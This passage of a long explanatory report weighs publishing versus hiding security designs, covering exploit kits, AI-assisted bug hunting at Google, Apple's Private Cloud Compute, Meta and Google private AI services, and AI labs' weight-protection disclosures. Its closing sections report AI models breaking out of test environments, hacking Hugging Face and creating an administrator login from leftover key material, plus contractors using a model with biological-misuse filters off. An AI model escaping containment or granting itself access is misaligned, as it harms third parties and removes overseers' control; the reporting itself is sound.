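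The later attackers apparently got working code from others rather than rediscovering the hardware feature, much as Swire's trespassers hear about the pit from a friend. Apple had fixed the flaws by then, so the kit threatened only phones without the updates. This supports the argument that secrecy delayed independent discovery, but the delay protected owners only because Apple fixed the flaws before the code spread. Later that month, Google's analysts reported DarkSword, another iPhone exploit kit that several groups had adopted.

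### Where the ways in lay

| Attack | Way in | Relation to what the company had published |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558 at Microsoft, 2023 | A stolen key and a missing check | Microsoft had documented the check, but its mail team left it out; the theft itself is unexplained |
| Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft, disclosed 2024 | A guessed password on an old test account | Current policy had not reached the account |
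| Google's Salesforce data, 2025 | Probably a deceptive phone call | Outside the system that the BeyondCorp articles describe |
| Operation Triangulation, 2019–2023 | A font flaw, then a hidden hardware feature | Apple had documented neither |
| Netflix shows, 2017 and 2024 | Break-ins at suppliers | Outside the systems that Netflix's tools protect |

None of these routes needed a published security design. The nearest thing to a harmful publication was an accident reported by Microsoft (2023), in which an employee contributing to open-source AI models posted a link in a public code repository that gave far too much access to an internal storage account. The security company Wiz found the link and told Microsoft. The link worked as a key, which even the strictest supporters of open design want companies to keep secret.

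### The falling cost of learning an undocumented system

Secrecy protects a system partly by making it tedious to figure out, and AI is very good at tedious work. *Hacking Google with A.I. for $500,000*, by the security researcher brutecat, describes three months of testing that began after an event for bug hunters in Mexico in October 2025. Google had been letting researchers see some of its source code, and brutecat writes that this revived an old interest in the company's systems.

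Google's apps and websites communicate with its servers through interfaces. Google produces machine-readable descriptions that list each interface's operations and the input each operation expects. Some are public documentation, while others cover internal interfaces. In July 2025 Google removed most of these descriptions from their usual web addresses. Brutecat still obtained descriptions of more than 1,500 interfaces and added copies saved during earlier research.

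An AI system then sorted the operations into groups and tried each one. At first it stopped after a few attempts, so brutecat changed the program to keep it running until it had tested everything. A person checked its findings and developed the promising ones. Google paid more than $500,000 in bounties for the results.

Most of the flaws were simple. Typically, an operation didn't check whether the user had permission to perform it. One flaw, in a chat assistant that Google hadn't yet released, would have let anyone who knew a user's email address read that user's conversations. The assistant held no customer data yet, but Google paid $30,000 for the report because its staff thought they would probably have missed the flaw before release.

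Studying 1,500 interfaces at one working day each would take a person about six years. Hardly anyone would do it, so simple mistakes in obscure places could survive for a long time. In Anderson's model, secrecy makes a flaw take λ times as long to find. When a machine can do most of the extra work, λ falls toward 1 and secrecy protects less than it used to.

Brutecat's AI worked well partly because the descriptions told it what input to send, so the research is weaker evidence about systems without them. Google's decision to remove the descriptions therefore made some sense, though brutecat doesn't report Google's reasons. The removal came too late to affect anyone who had already saved copies, and it also made the work harder for honest researchers.

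The owner of a system can test it with more information than any outsider has. Microsoft now runs a group of AI agents that examine a cloud service's source code, settings and network connections together, and says its engineers confirmed more than 90% of the agents' findings. Cheap testing could therefore favor defenders if they test before attackers do and fix what they find.

### What the absence of a traced case proves

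No one has traced the way in to a published security design in any of the six attacks on Microsoft, Google, Apple and Netflix's suppliers, counting the two Netflix leaks separately. This is evidence that publication wasn't the main danger. The test account's password would have been just as easy to guess if Microsoft had never released the SDL, and the telephone callers would have had the same success if Google had never published its articles.

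Six cases can't establish that publication is harmless, however. Suppose that published designs actually help intruders in one attack out of three, and that investigators always find out. The chance of seeing no such case among six independent attacks would be

(2/3)^6 ≈ 9%

If investigators recognize only half of the cases in which a publication helped, the chance rises to

(5/6)^6 ≈ 33%

so a clean record would be quite unsurprising. The real cases are also famous ones, not a random sample, and in the most serious of them nobody knows how the intruders got the key.

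In 2021, Storm-0558 got into Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought the year before. The group opened internal documents, and Microsoft believes it was looking for information on how the company managed its cloud and identity systems. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the group behind Operation Aurora similarly wanted to know where companies kept the source code for their login systems, which engineers worked on it, and how they managed the keys.

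Intruders with years of experience evidently thought such information worth stealing. Because Microsoft kept it secret, they had to break in to read it, which took time and gave the company a chance to catch them that it missed. The SDL papers, Apple's guide, the BeyondCorp articles and Netflix's code contain nothing as specific as a map of where a company keeps its signing keys, so their record is not evidence of what would happen to a company that published one.

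## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and other AI services that outsiders can inspect, 2024–2026

Readers of the SDL papers and the BeyondCorp articles had to trust that Microsoft and Google followed their own designs. In June 2024 Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, a cloud service meant to require much less trust, because outsiders could examine the software and a customer's phone could check that Apple's servers were running it.

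Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests that are too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that methods for computing on encrypted data don't scale to large language models, so servers that Apple controls have to process each request in readable form, even if it contains a private email.

Most companies protect users' data by promising not to keep it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains why that is weak. A new version of the software might record private data by accident, or an administrator fixing an outage might copy it, and no outsider would know. Apple therefore wanted technical limits on what its servers could do. The servers should use personal data only to answer the request and then delete it. Administrators should have no way around these limits, and it should be impractical to attack one chosen user. Researchers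 should be able to verify all of this.

### One email on its way through the cloud

When an iPhone sends a request to Private Cloud Compute, such as to summarize a long email from a doctor, it has to show that it may use the service without revealing whose phone it is. According to *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026), Apple gives the phone a long-lived token, which the phone exchanges for a batch of one-time tokens. The phone then attaches one of these to each request.

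Apple signs the tokens without seeing them, using a technique called a blind signature. Apple has a public key, made up of the numbers n and e, and a secret number d. To get token m signed, the phone picks a random number r and sends

m × r^e mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Apple raises this to the power d and returns m^d × r mod n, because raising r^e to the power d gives back r. The phone divides by r and is left with m^d, a valid signature on m.

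In a small example, n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the token is 5 and the random number is 2. Apple receives 7 and returns 28, which the phone divides by the random number to get the signature, 14. Anyone can check the signature, because 14^3 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. When the phone later presents 5 and 14, Apple can't match them to the 7 and 28 it handled before. Real keys are hundreds of digits long.

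Next, the phone requests available servers. Each one supplies an attestation, cryptographic evidence of the software it is running, including a fingerprint of every program. The phone also checks a certificate showing that the server is genuine Apple hardware. It then looks for the fingerprints in a transparency log, a public record of software releases that Apple can add to but can't secretly edit. If the fingerprints match, the phone encrypts Maria's request so that only those servers can read it.

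The request travels through another company's relay, which can see Maria's internet address but can't read the email. The relay hides the address from Apple's server, which reads the email, writes the summary, sends it back and deletes the data. If any data is left on the server's storage by mistake, it becomes unreadable at the next restart, because the server creates new encryption keys each time and doesn't keep the old ones.

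Encrypting to only a few servers limits the damage if an intruder takes one over. If Apple had 10,000 servers and each phone encrypted to 20 of them, one hijacked server could decrypt at most 0.2% of requests. Over 100 requests, the chance that it could decrypt at least one of Maria's would be

1 − 0.998^100 ≈ 18%

These numbers are invented, and the intruder would still have to get hold of the right request and recognize it as hers.

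The log matters most if Apple misbehaves or a government forces it to. Apple could have signed the software that the FBI wanted for the San Bernardino iPhone without anyone else seeing it. If a court ordered Apple to sign PCC software that copied requests, phones wouldn't send requests to servers running it until Apple listed it in the public log. The log can't stop Apple from listing and using such software, but it makes doing so secretly much harder.

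### What Apple released, and what outsiders still can't check

Apple gave selected researchers and auditors early access to its Private Cloud Compute materials, then opened them to everyone on October 24, 2024 (MacRumors, *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities*, 2024). Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a detailed security guide, source code for some important components, and a virtual research environment that runs the server software on an ordinary Mac with at least 16 GB of memory. Researchers can start a release, change it, watch it handle requests and check the log for consistency.

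Apple also extended its bug bounty to PCC. The maximum rewards show which failures worried it most:

| What the researcher achieves | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Running any code with any permissions, from a remote attack | $1,000,000 |
| Reading request data outside the protected area, from a remote attack | $250,000 |
| Reading such data from a privileged position in the network | $150,000 |
| Running code that attestation doesn't cover | $100,000 |
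| Finding an accidental leak caused by deployment or configuration | $50,000 |

Letting outsiders inspect the running software is the most demanding kind of publication, but it still has gaps. Apple publishes every production release in compiled form, but only part of the source code. Dittmar and colleagues point out that the builds aren't reproducible, so a researcher can't compile the source and confirm that it produces the same program. The attestation proves which program is running, but not that it was built from the source code Apple published.

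Apple promises to publish software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if a related software update comes out. Phones may therefore trust a release for up to three months before any outsider has read it. If the release contained malicious code, researchers would probably find it too late to protect people who had already used the release, though the log would preserve the evidence.

The research environment is a simulation, slightly modified to run on a Mac, and it uses demonstration models. Researchers can't use it to check whether somebody tampered with a real server's chips between the factory and the data center, or whether the relay company secretly shares addresses with Apple.

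### The start-up flaw

A researcher called Drinor at the security company Sentry made the best-documented find, a flaw in the program that sets up a PCC server when the server starts. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the program unpacks each software package it downloads into a separate folder, but didn't check whether file names inside the package pointed outside that folder. A malicious package could therefore write files elsewhere in the server's storage, with the highest level of permission, before most of the normal protections had started.

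Drinor used this to plant a settings file that made the server's log-forwarding program send logs to a machine Drinor controlled. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, the logs included which app had made a request, the type of task, the length of the prompt and answer, and how quickly the model responded. None of this was the text of anyone's email, but Apple's own source code marked some of it as unsuitable for public logs.

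The bigger problem was that Maria's phone could not have told a tampered server from a clean one. Attestation covered the approved software but not the files on the server's writable storage, and one of those files could change what the approved software did.

The flaw would have been hard to use against real users. According to Apple's description in the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an attacker would need a "privileged network position". Sentry's attack also required supplying the server's configuration. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) lists a severity of 6.5 out of 10 and a CISA assessment that found no exploitation. Drinor tested only the research environment, not Apple's production servers.

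Apple paid a $150,000 bounty, the maximum for an attack on data from a privileged network position, and fixed the flaw in release 5E290.3. In describing the fix, Apple mentioned better checking of file paths but didn't say whether attestation now covers the writable files. If it doesn't, another flaw that lets an attacker plant a file could have the same effect.

The link between publication and repair is unusually clear in this case. Drinor found the flaw in the environment that Apple had released, and the published source code contained a validation function that could have stopped the attack but was empty. Thinkst had no comparable material for Google's access proxy.

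The same materials could have helped an attacker find the flaw, but an attacker would also have needed a way into Apple's network. Drinor needed only a Mac and could collect a large reward. Apple's later list of rewards still includes $1 million for the most serious attack on PCC.

### Tokens that worked more than once

Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the client software on Macs and iPhones, then changed the tokens stored on their own devices to see which ones the live servers would accept.

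| Test | What the name, documentation or source code suggests | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combine one device's long-lived token with another's one-time tokens | The server checks that they belong together | The request succeeded |
| Use a one-time token again | The server refuses it | It worked between two and five times |
| Erase the signature on the long-lived token | The server checks the signature | The request succeeded |
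| Erase the whole long-lived token | The server refuses it | The request failed |

None of this let the researchers read anyone else's requests, and they still needed a valid one-time token each time. The checks mostly protect Apple from people who overuse a free service. But the published source code contains a signature check that the live service apparently doesn't perform, so a researcher who had only read the code would have wrongly concluded that the servers perform it.

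The researchers also found that each one-time token carries a number linking it to the long-lived token. A server that receives all the pieces could be used to link several requests to the same device, but not to identify whose device it was. Apple reduces this risk by giving all the pieces only to the server that handles the request.

Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but it didn't change the protocol or the checks. The clarification makes the guide more accurate. Keeping the existing design may be reasonable for checks that mainly limit abuse, but users still have a weaker version of what Apple originally described.

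One result in Apple's favor was that the model's answers didn't depend on what the same user had asked before, as one would expect if the servers don't keep requests. This is weak evidence, though, because a server could secretly copy every request without changing its answers.

The study also found that users can't restrict the phone to its local models, and that the phone doesn't notify them when it sends data to PCC. It proofreads an email on the device, for example, but uses the cloud to summarize one. Most users therefore probably don't know when they are relying on PCC.

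### What the auditors covered

Auditors check some of what researchers can't check from a Mac. Apple commissioned the accounting firm EY to examine how it provisions PCC servers, meaning how it checks new machines and issues the certificates that phones look for. In a SOC 3 report, a standard type of auditor's statement, EY concluded that the controls had worked effectively in the year to April 30, 2026.

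Each server must pass five checks before it gets a certificate, and people from three separate Apple teams must take part. This reduces the risk of tampering on the way from the factory. The audit doesn't cover the AI services themselves, Apple's wider security program, or the physical security that outside companies provide at data centers Apple rents. It also wouldn't have been expected to find Drinor's flaw, which was in the software of a server that could have passed every hardware check.

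The report opens with a notice restricting who may rely on it or share it. Such notices are common in auditing, but this one is odd for a system whose selling point is that anyone can inspect it.

### Moving into Google's data centers

At first PCC ran only on Apple's own chips. In June 2026 Apple announced that some new features, which use models built with Google's Gemini technology, would run on Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that PCC's five requirements stay the same and that Apple devices will trust only software Apple has approved. The servers use Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. Google Cloud says the two companies developed open-source software for the host machines.

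Those processors provide a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read it. The chip also signs the attestation, so anyone who extracts its signing key could forge that evidence and pass off a tampered server as safe.

In December 2024, researchers at European universities published BadRAM, an attack that uses about $10 of equipment to make a memory module report a false size. The attack defeated AMD's protections and attestation, and AMD responded with new firmware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack that places a device costing under $1,000 between the processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys from machines with Intel and AMD protections and showed that the attack could also undermine NVIDIA's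 protections.

Both attacks require access to the hardware, which is hard to get in a guarded data center. But the operator's own staff have that access, and they are the people these systems are supposed to keep out.

Flaws that can be exploited without physical access to the hardware also keep appearing. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports three that could expose one program's data to another inside the same virtual machine, a simulated computer that a cloud customer rents. The boundary between those programs is separate from the one that keeps the cloud operator out, so the flaws aren't evidence that AMD's confidential computing has failed.

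Apple says it doesn't rely on this hardware alone. It keeps a tamper-evident list of every Google machine in the service, and it requires attestation evidence from at least two independent manufacturers wherever a compromised component could leak user data. One stolen Intel key should therefore not be enough for an attacker. It is harder to judge whether the arrangement holds up, because at launch Apple was still phasing in the full protections over the summer and had promised the research tools and updated guide for later in the year.

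### Meta's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them, which makes it difficult to offer AI summaries. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a request path much like Apple's. It uses anonymous credentials and an outside relay, and the phone checks the server's attestation against records held by a third party. The servers use protected environments from AMD and NVIDIA.

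Meta published the technical white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* in June 2025 and has updated it twice, most recently in October 2026. Researchers can also query a Meta service that reports which software the servers are running. But Meta's bounty page, *WhatsApp Private Processing*, describes parts of the code only as "expected to be open-sourced", so outsiders have had less to examine than with PCC.

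Meta paid two companies for thorough reviews and let them publish the results. Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks and found 28 issues, eight of them high severity, according to its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025). One issue was that attestation didn't guarantee freshness, so a phone couldn't be sure that the evidence described the server's current state. An attacker might have been able to present old evidence from before the server was compromised.

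Another finding was that changing encryption keys could reveal users' identities. If a dishonest server gives Maria a key that nobody else has, it can recognize every request encrypted with that key, even if the relay hides her address. Apple's token scheme tries to prevent the same kind of recognition in a different way.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) says the serious flaws found in the audit could have let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees, and explains how Meta fixed notable ones. The full report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), includes a review of the fixes.

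The other reviewer, the security company NCC Group, also retested Meta's fixes (NCC Group, 2025). Its review found 21 issues, bringing the total for both reviews to 49, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* reports that NCC Group spent 115 person-days on the work and thought the privacy protections were strong, but warned that they depended on certain critical components.

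### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's equivalent supplements the AI on phones such as its Pixel with models in its data centers. NCC Group also reviewed this system, spending 100 person-days on it between spring and fall 2025. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) published a summary of the review in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*.

Google's design requires users to trust the company more than Apple's does. Maria's iPhone checks a PCC server's evidence itself, whereas a phone using Google's service encrypts to a fixed Google key and relies on two internal Google systems to let only genuine servers use that key. Borg Prime checks each server's attestation and issues a permit, and the other system holds the key and decrypts only with that permit.

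The reviewers thought this would protect users well against a rogue administrator. Google "as a whole organization" could still access the data, for example by having Borg Prime issue a false permit. They considered this unavoidable in some form, because the designer of the chip that runs the model could build in a way to leak data. The same is true of Apple's chips. But a company has fewer ways to cheat unnoticed if it has to put its server software in a public log that phones check.

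NCC Group rated the most notable problems as low risk or hard to exploit. In one, someone who can see when a user's phone sends a request and when a server receives one might match the two by their timing, despite the relay. Google responded that this would be difficult because so many people use the service at once.

Some of the evidence came from demonstrations by Google. Google had turned off crash snapshots, which could have contained private data. The reviewers lacked permission to test this themselves, so they watched over a shared screen while Google crashed the programs. They also couldn't confirm that the three programs they examined were the only ones that handled readable user data.

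At the time of the review, Google published fingerprints of the programs its servers ran, but not the programs themselves. Outsiders can use a fingerprint to detect that a program has changed, but not to learn what it does. Google said that in later releases it would let experts inspect attestation evidence, make more of the code available and add the service to its bug bounty.

The service has also been changing since the 2025 review, which described servers that keep user data only in temporary memory, for as short a time as possible. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, September 2026) reported that Google wanted the service to remember things for users across their devices. A server that stores this information between requests can't delete everything after each one, so the plan needs different protections and a new review.

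| Service | What outsiders got | Who examined it | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's PCC | Server programs, partial source code, a research version for Macs | Sentry, Dittmar and colleagues, and EY for provisioning | A start-up flaw that attestation missed; token checks weaker than described |
| Meta's Private Processing | A white paper and a service for checking attestation | Trail of Bits and NCC Group | 49 issues, at least eight of high severity |
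| Google's Private AI Compute | Program fingerprints and an open-source connection library | Anderson and colleagues at NCC Group | Mostly low-rated flaws; Google as a whole could still reach the data |

The counts can't be used to rank the three services because the reviews were done under different conditions. Trail of Bits and NCC Group had Meta's help and weeks of paid time, while anyone studying PCC chose their own target. Google's review excluded the AMD platform under its servers, which may partly explain a low number of serious findings there.

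### Anthropic's design, and a different thing to protect

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published a design study rather than a service that customers' devices can check. *Confidential Inference Systems*, released in June 2025 with the security company Pattern Labs, covers running AI models so that sensitive data stays encrypted except inside an environment that can prove which software it is running. It also discusses the risks of such systems, including hardware flaws. Pattern Labs helped write the paper, so its involvement isn't an independent review.

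The paper considers both user data and model weights as things to protect. PCC, Private Processing and Private AI Compute mainly try to protect user data by stopping the operator from reading what a customer sends. Protecting weights means stopping thieves from copying something the operator already has.

Attestation can help protect both Maria's email and a developer's model weights. Her phone releases the email only to a server that proves it is running approved software, and the developer could release the key to its encrypted weights on the same condition. But a PCC server can delete an email within seconds, while the weights have to stay available for as long as the company offers the model. The weights are also on machines that customers' phones never contact, such as those that trained the model. An engineer who is allowed to copy them from there could do so even if every server answering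 customers were perfectly secure.

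## AI developers publish accounts of their own security, 2024–2026

Since 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published partial descriptions of how they protect the machines that train their models and store the weights. Apple lets outsiders inspect the software that answers its customers' requests, but nobody outside these companies can inspect the machines they describe. Readers have to take most of the descriptions on trust, as they did with BeyondCorp.

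*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost OpenAI $78 million and training Gemini Ultra cost Google nearly $200 million. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense. Running a stolen model costs less than a cent per thousand words, and the developer cannot see or block what the thief does with it.

### OpenAI's research supercomputers

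In May 2024, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposed six security measures. A month later, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* described the company's existing security.

Suppose a researcher wants to test an unreleased model. She uses a program called AccessManager to request access to the storage that holds the weights. GPT-4 may suggest a narrower permission than she had in mind, and more than one person has to approve the request. The permission expires after a set period. If an intruder takes over her account and tries to send the weights to an outside server, the network blocks the transfer because it allows connections only to approved internet addresses.

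In its post, OpenAI named the products it uses, including Microsoft's Azure cloud and Entra ID, which handles logins. The post probably gave away little, because OpenAI's use of Azure was already widely known in the industry. An intruder could still conclude from it that a flaw in Microsoft's login system might open a way into OpenAI, and Storm-0558 had exploited such a flaw a year earlier.

OpenAI left out how many people must approve a request, how long a permission lasts and which addresses are on the list. It wrote that details of its detection systems were "intentionally withheld". It said that research sometimes requires exceptions but did not say how many it had granted, which is the number a skeptical reader would most like to see after Google's experience with BeyondCorp. A consultancy had tried to break into the research systems, but OpenAI published neither the consultancy's name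 nor its findings. OpenAI was still looking for a suitable compliance standard.

### Anthropic's limit on outgoing data

Anthropic published a longer account in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological or similar weapons, so it applied stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new security controls involved.

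An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval on the spot. Anthropic had discussed this control in a July 2023 post, eleven months before OpenAI described something similar. Two-person rules are much older than either company, so OpenAI didn't necessarily copy Anthropic.

Anthropic considered another control more experimental. It limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which works because the weights of a large model are enormous. The time a thief needs is

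time = size of the weights / rate of transfer

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief could copy them in 27 minutes over a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second. If the company limits the connection to 10 million bits a second, the theft takes more than 18 days, and somebody has a good chance of noticing. Even if the thief compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, copying them would take over four days.

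The example also shows that a developer could publish a strict limit with little added risk, but has good reason to keep a loose one secret. A thief who knows that the alarm goes off at 10 million bits a second can avoid it by sending 9 million, but then needs almost three weeks to steal the weights. If the alarm goes off only at a billion bits a second, the same method takes about five hours.

Anthropic gave no figure. It called the limits preliminary and expected them to become low enough "over time". It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining tasks. This is more candid than Google's early articles, although Anthropic didn't say how many exceptions there were.

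The document is most specific about which attackers the protections should stop. These include criminal gangs, corporate spies and states running broad, untargeted campaigns, but not states that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, whom it defined as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. The standard therefore didn't cover the employees best placed to steal the weights, though the two-person rule still applied to them.

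Limits on outgoing data don't protect small secrets either. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of the techniques behind a model. Competitors can also imitate a model by training their own on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers defenses against distillation, according to the security blog rud.is (2026).

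### RAND's five levels

In 2024, RAND gave readers a way to judge whether a list of controls is enough. It sorted attackers into five classes and defined a security level (SL) for each. A company reaches a level if it can probably stop most attacks by that class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of their effort |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
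| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in routine operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The same agencies when the target is a top priority | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

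Anthropic's 2025 standard falls somewhat short of SL3 on this scale because it does not cover insiders with access to the weights. RAND considered SL5 out of reach at the time and thought developers would need government help to achieve it.

The levels rest on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people, 14 of whom worked at leading AI companies, and averaged their opinions on which attackers could carry out which attacks. *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 distinct ways to attack. Irregular's chief executive helped write the RAND report, and the firm, then called Pattern Labs, wrote the paper on confidential inference with Anthropic. The companies being assessed therefore had some part in setting the standard, which is hard to avoid in a small field.

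Developers use the levels mostly to describe what future models will need. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, lists dangerous capabilities and the security each one calls for. The September 2025 version recommends roughly SL2 for a model that could help amateurs build weapons of mass destruction and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. It presents these levels as recommendations for the whole field and gives far less detail than OpenAI or Anthropic do about the controls that protect Google's weights today.

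Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, makes a similar distinction. It recommends roughly SL4 security across the industry once models can replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons, or can do the work of Anthropic's whole research staff. Anthropic promises to keep its own protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to run ambitious research projects on security. It says it can't commit to meeting the industry-wide recommendation alone, because a developer that stopped to improve its security might fall behind less careful ones.

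The policy's security goals are public targets that Anthropic will grade itself on. Anthropic says they are not hard commitments, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also notes this. One early goal was to launch the research projects. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had launched them and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. Launching a project is an easy goal to meet, and meeting it shows little about how hard the weights are to steal.

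Outsiders can't learn from these accounts what security level a company has reached. *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, estimates the companies' levels because nobody states them publicly. A company at SL2 has an obvious reason not to reveal weak security, and one at SL4 might not want to provoke attackers into testing it.

### OpenAI's new rules after a breakout

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which is mainly about containing models rather than keeping thieves out. Both problems involve controlling the same network, since a model that can reach the internet without permission could also send its own weights there.

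OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks while it strengthened its systems. It began requiring stricter isolation for any task that runs model-written code, and it added controls so that a single hijacked program couldn't reach the internet on its own. But it had only "started implementing" the full requirements, and many tasks were still on hold until engineers could move them to the new environments.

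The post also gives response times that an attacker could use. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. A thief who triggers such an alert might therefore have about an hour, which is enough time to copy the 2-terabyte model twice at 10 billion bits a second, but only about 0.2% of it at 10 million. Publishing the response times is harmless if the other defenses are good, and it lets outsiders hold OpenAI to its targets.

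### What developers must disclose, and to whom

Until recently, developers could decide whether to publish any of this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from theft. A developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

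SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false statements about how they follow their frameworks. This makes explicit for AI developers the legal risk that Rich Mogull saw in Apple's guide. But developers must report stolen weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service might not have to be reported.

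The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and was due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

The European Union asks developers to disclose more, but mostly to regulators. Its AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their unredacted frameworks. The public gets at most a summary, without details that would weaken the defenses or reveal business secrets. Signatories must report a serious breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days, even if it has hurt no one.

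*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, lists six companies in the United States that have also accepted outside auditors: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards a month later. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The controls Reuters describes are meant to stop models from getting into other systems, so an auditor could review them without checking who can copy the weights. None of the listed commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's findings.

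Anthropic (2025) removed text from its pilot risk report if it would increase the risk of misuse, or if it was commercially sensitive without enough public benefit to justify publishing it. An internal review team and METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, saw the full text and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. In a 2026 report, Anthropic kept the same grounds for redaction but promised the removed text only to "some external reviewers". Since April 2026, the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board has had the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

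### What followed publication

The disclosures have drawn more commentary than testing because outsiders can test little of what they contain. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complained that the 2026 policy broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. But thezvi was grateful for the 186-page risk report that Anthropic published that August, writing in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it revealed alarming things the company hadn't been obliged to disclose. Thezvi added that this was reassuring only if Anthropic wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

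The August report corrected an earlier one and, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, also described an intrusion. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use the models. For several weeks they could use models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which they could use for about two weeks without filters against biological misuse. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off access within 90 minutes.

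Ninety minutes was enough to cut off the contractors' access because they had not taken the model's weights. Anthropic could stop the model from answering by cancelling a stolen key, but it would have had no way to shut off a stolen copy of the model.

Other known incidents have no apparent link to the published designs either. An intruder got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023, more than a year before the company described its research systems. In March 2026, documents about an unreleased Anthropic model leaked, as Curry (2026) reported in *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns*. As far as the companies have disclosed, none of these incidents involved stolen weights.

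The Hugging Face attack is a bigger problem for OpenAI's 2024 account, which said its research network blocked all outgoing traffic except to approved addresses. Two years later, models in a test got out anyway. OpenAI had called its description a snapshot and allowed for exceptions, so the account wasn't necessarily false. But a reader who trusted it in June 2026 would have been too confident, and would have had no way to know.

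OpenAI's investigators later found warning signs from weeks before the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), another internal model had used leftover signing-key material to create an administrator login for itself. The Stack reported that an OpenAI engineer had described a similar risk on July 1 in a public talk on isolating programs. There is no sign that the models learned anything from the talk or the 2024 post. Models could learn from such accounts, though, because developers train them on internet text that can include descriptions of the defenses meant to contain them, a risk Microsoft and Apple did not have to consider.

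At the end of July, Anthropic reported three similar incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfiguration in another company's test environment, which gave the models internet access. After the disclosure, Rep. Casar's office sent a follow-up letter asking what period and which models the company's review of 141,006 test runs covered, and whether it could now confirm that these three incidents were the only ones.

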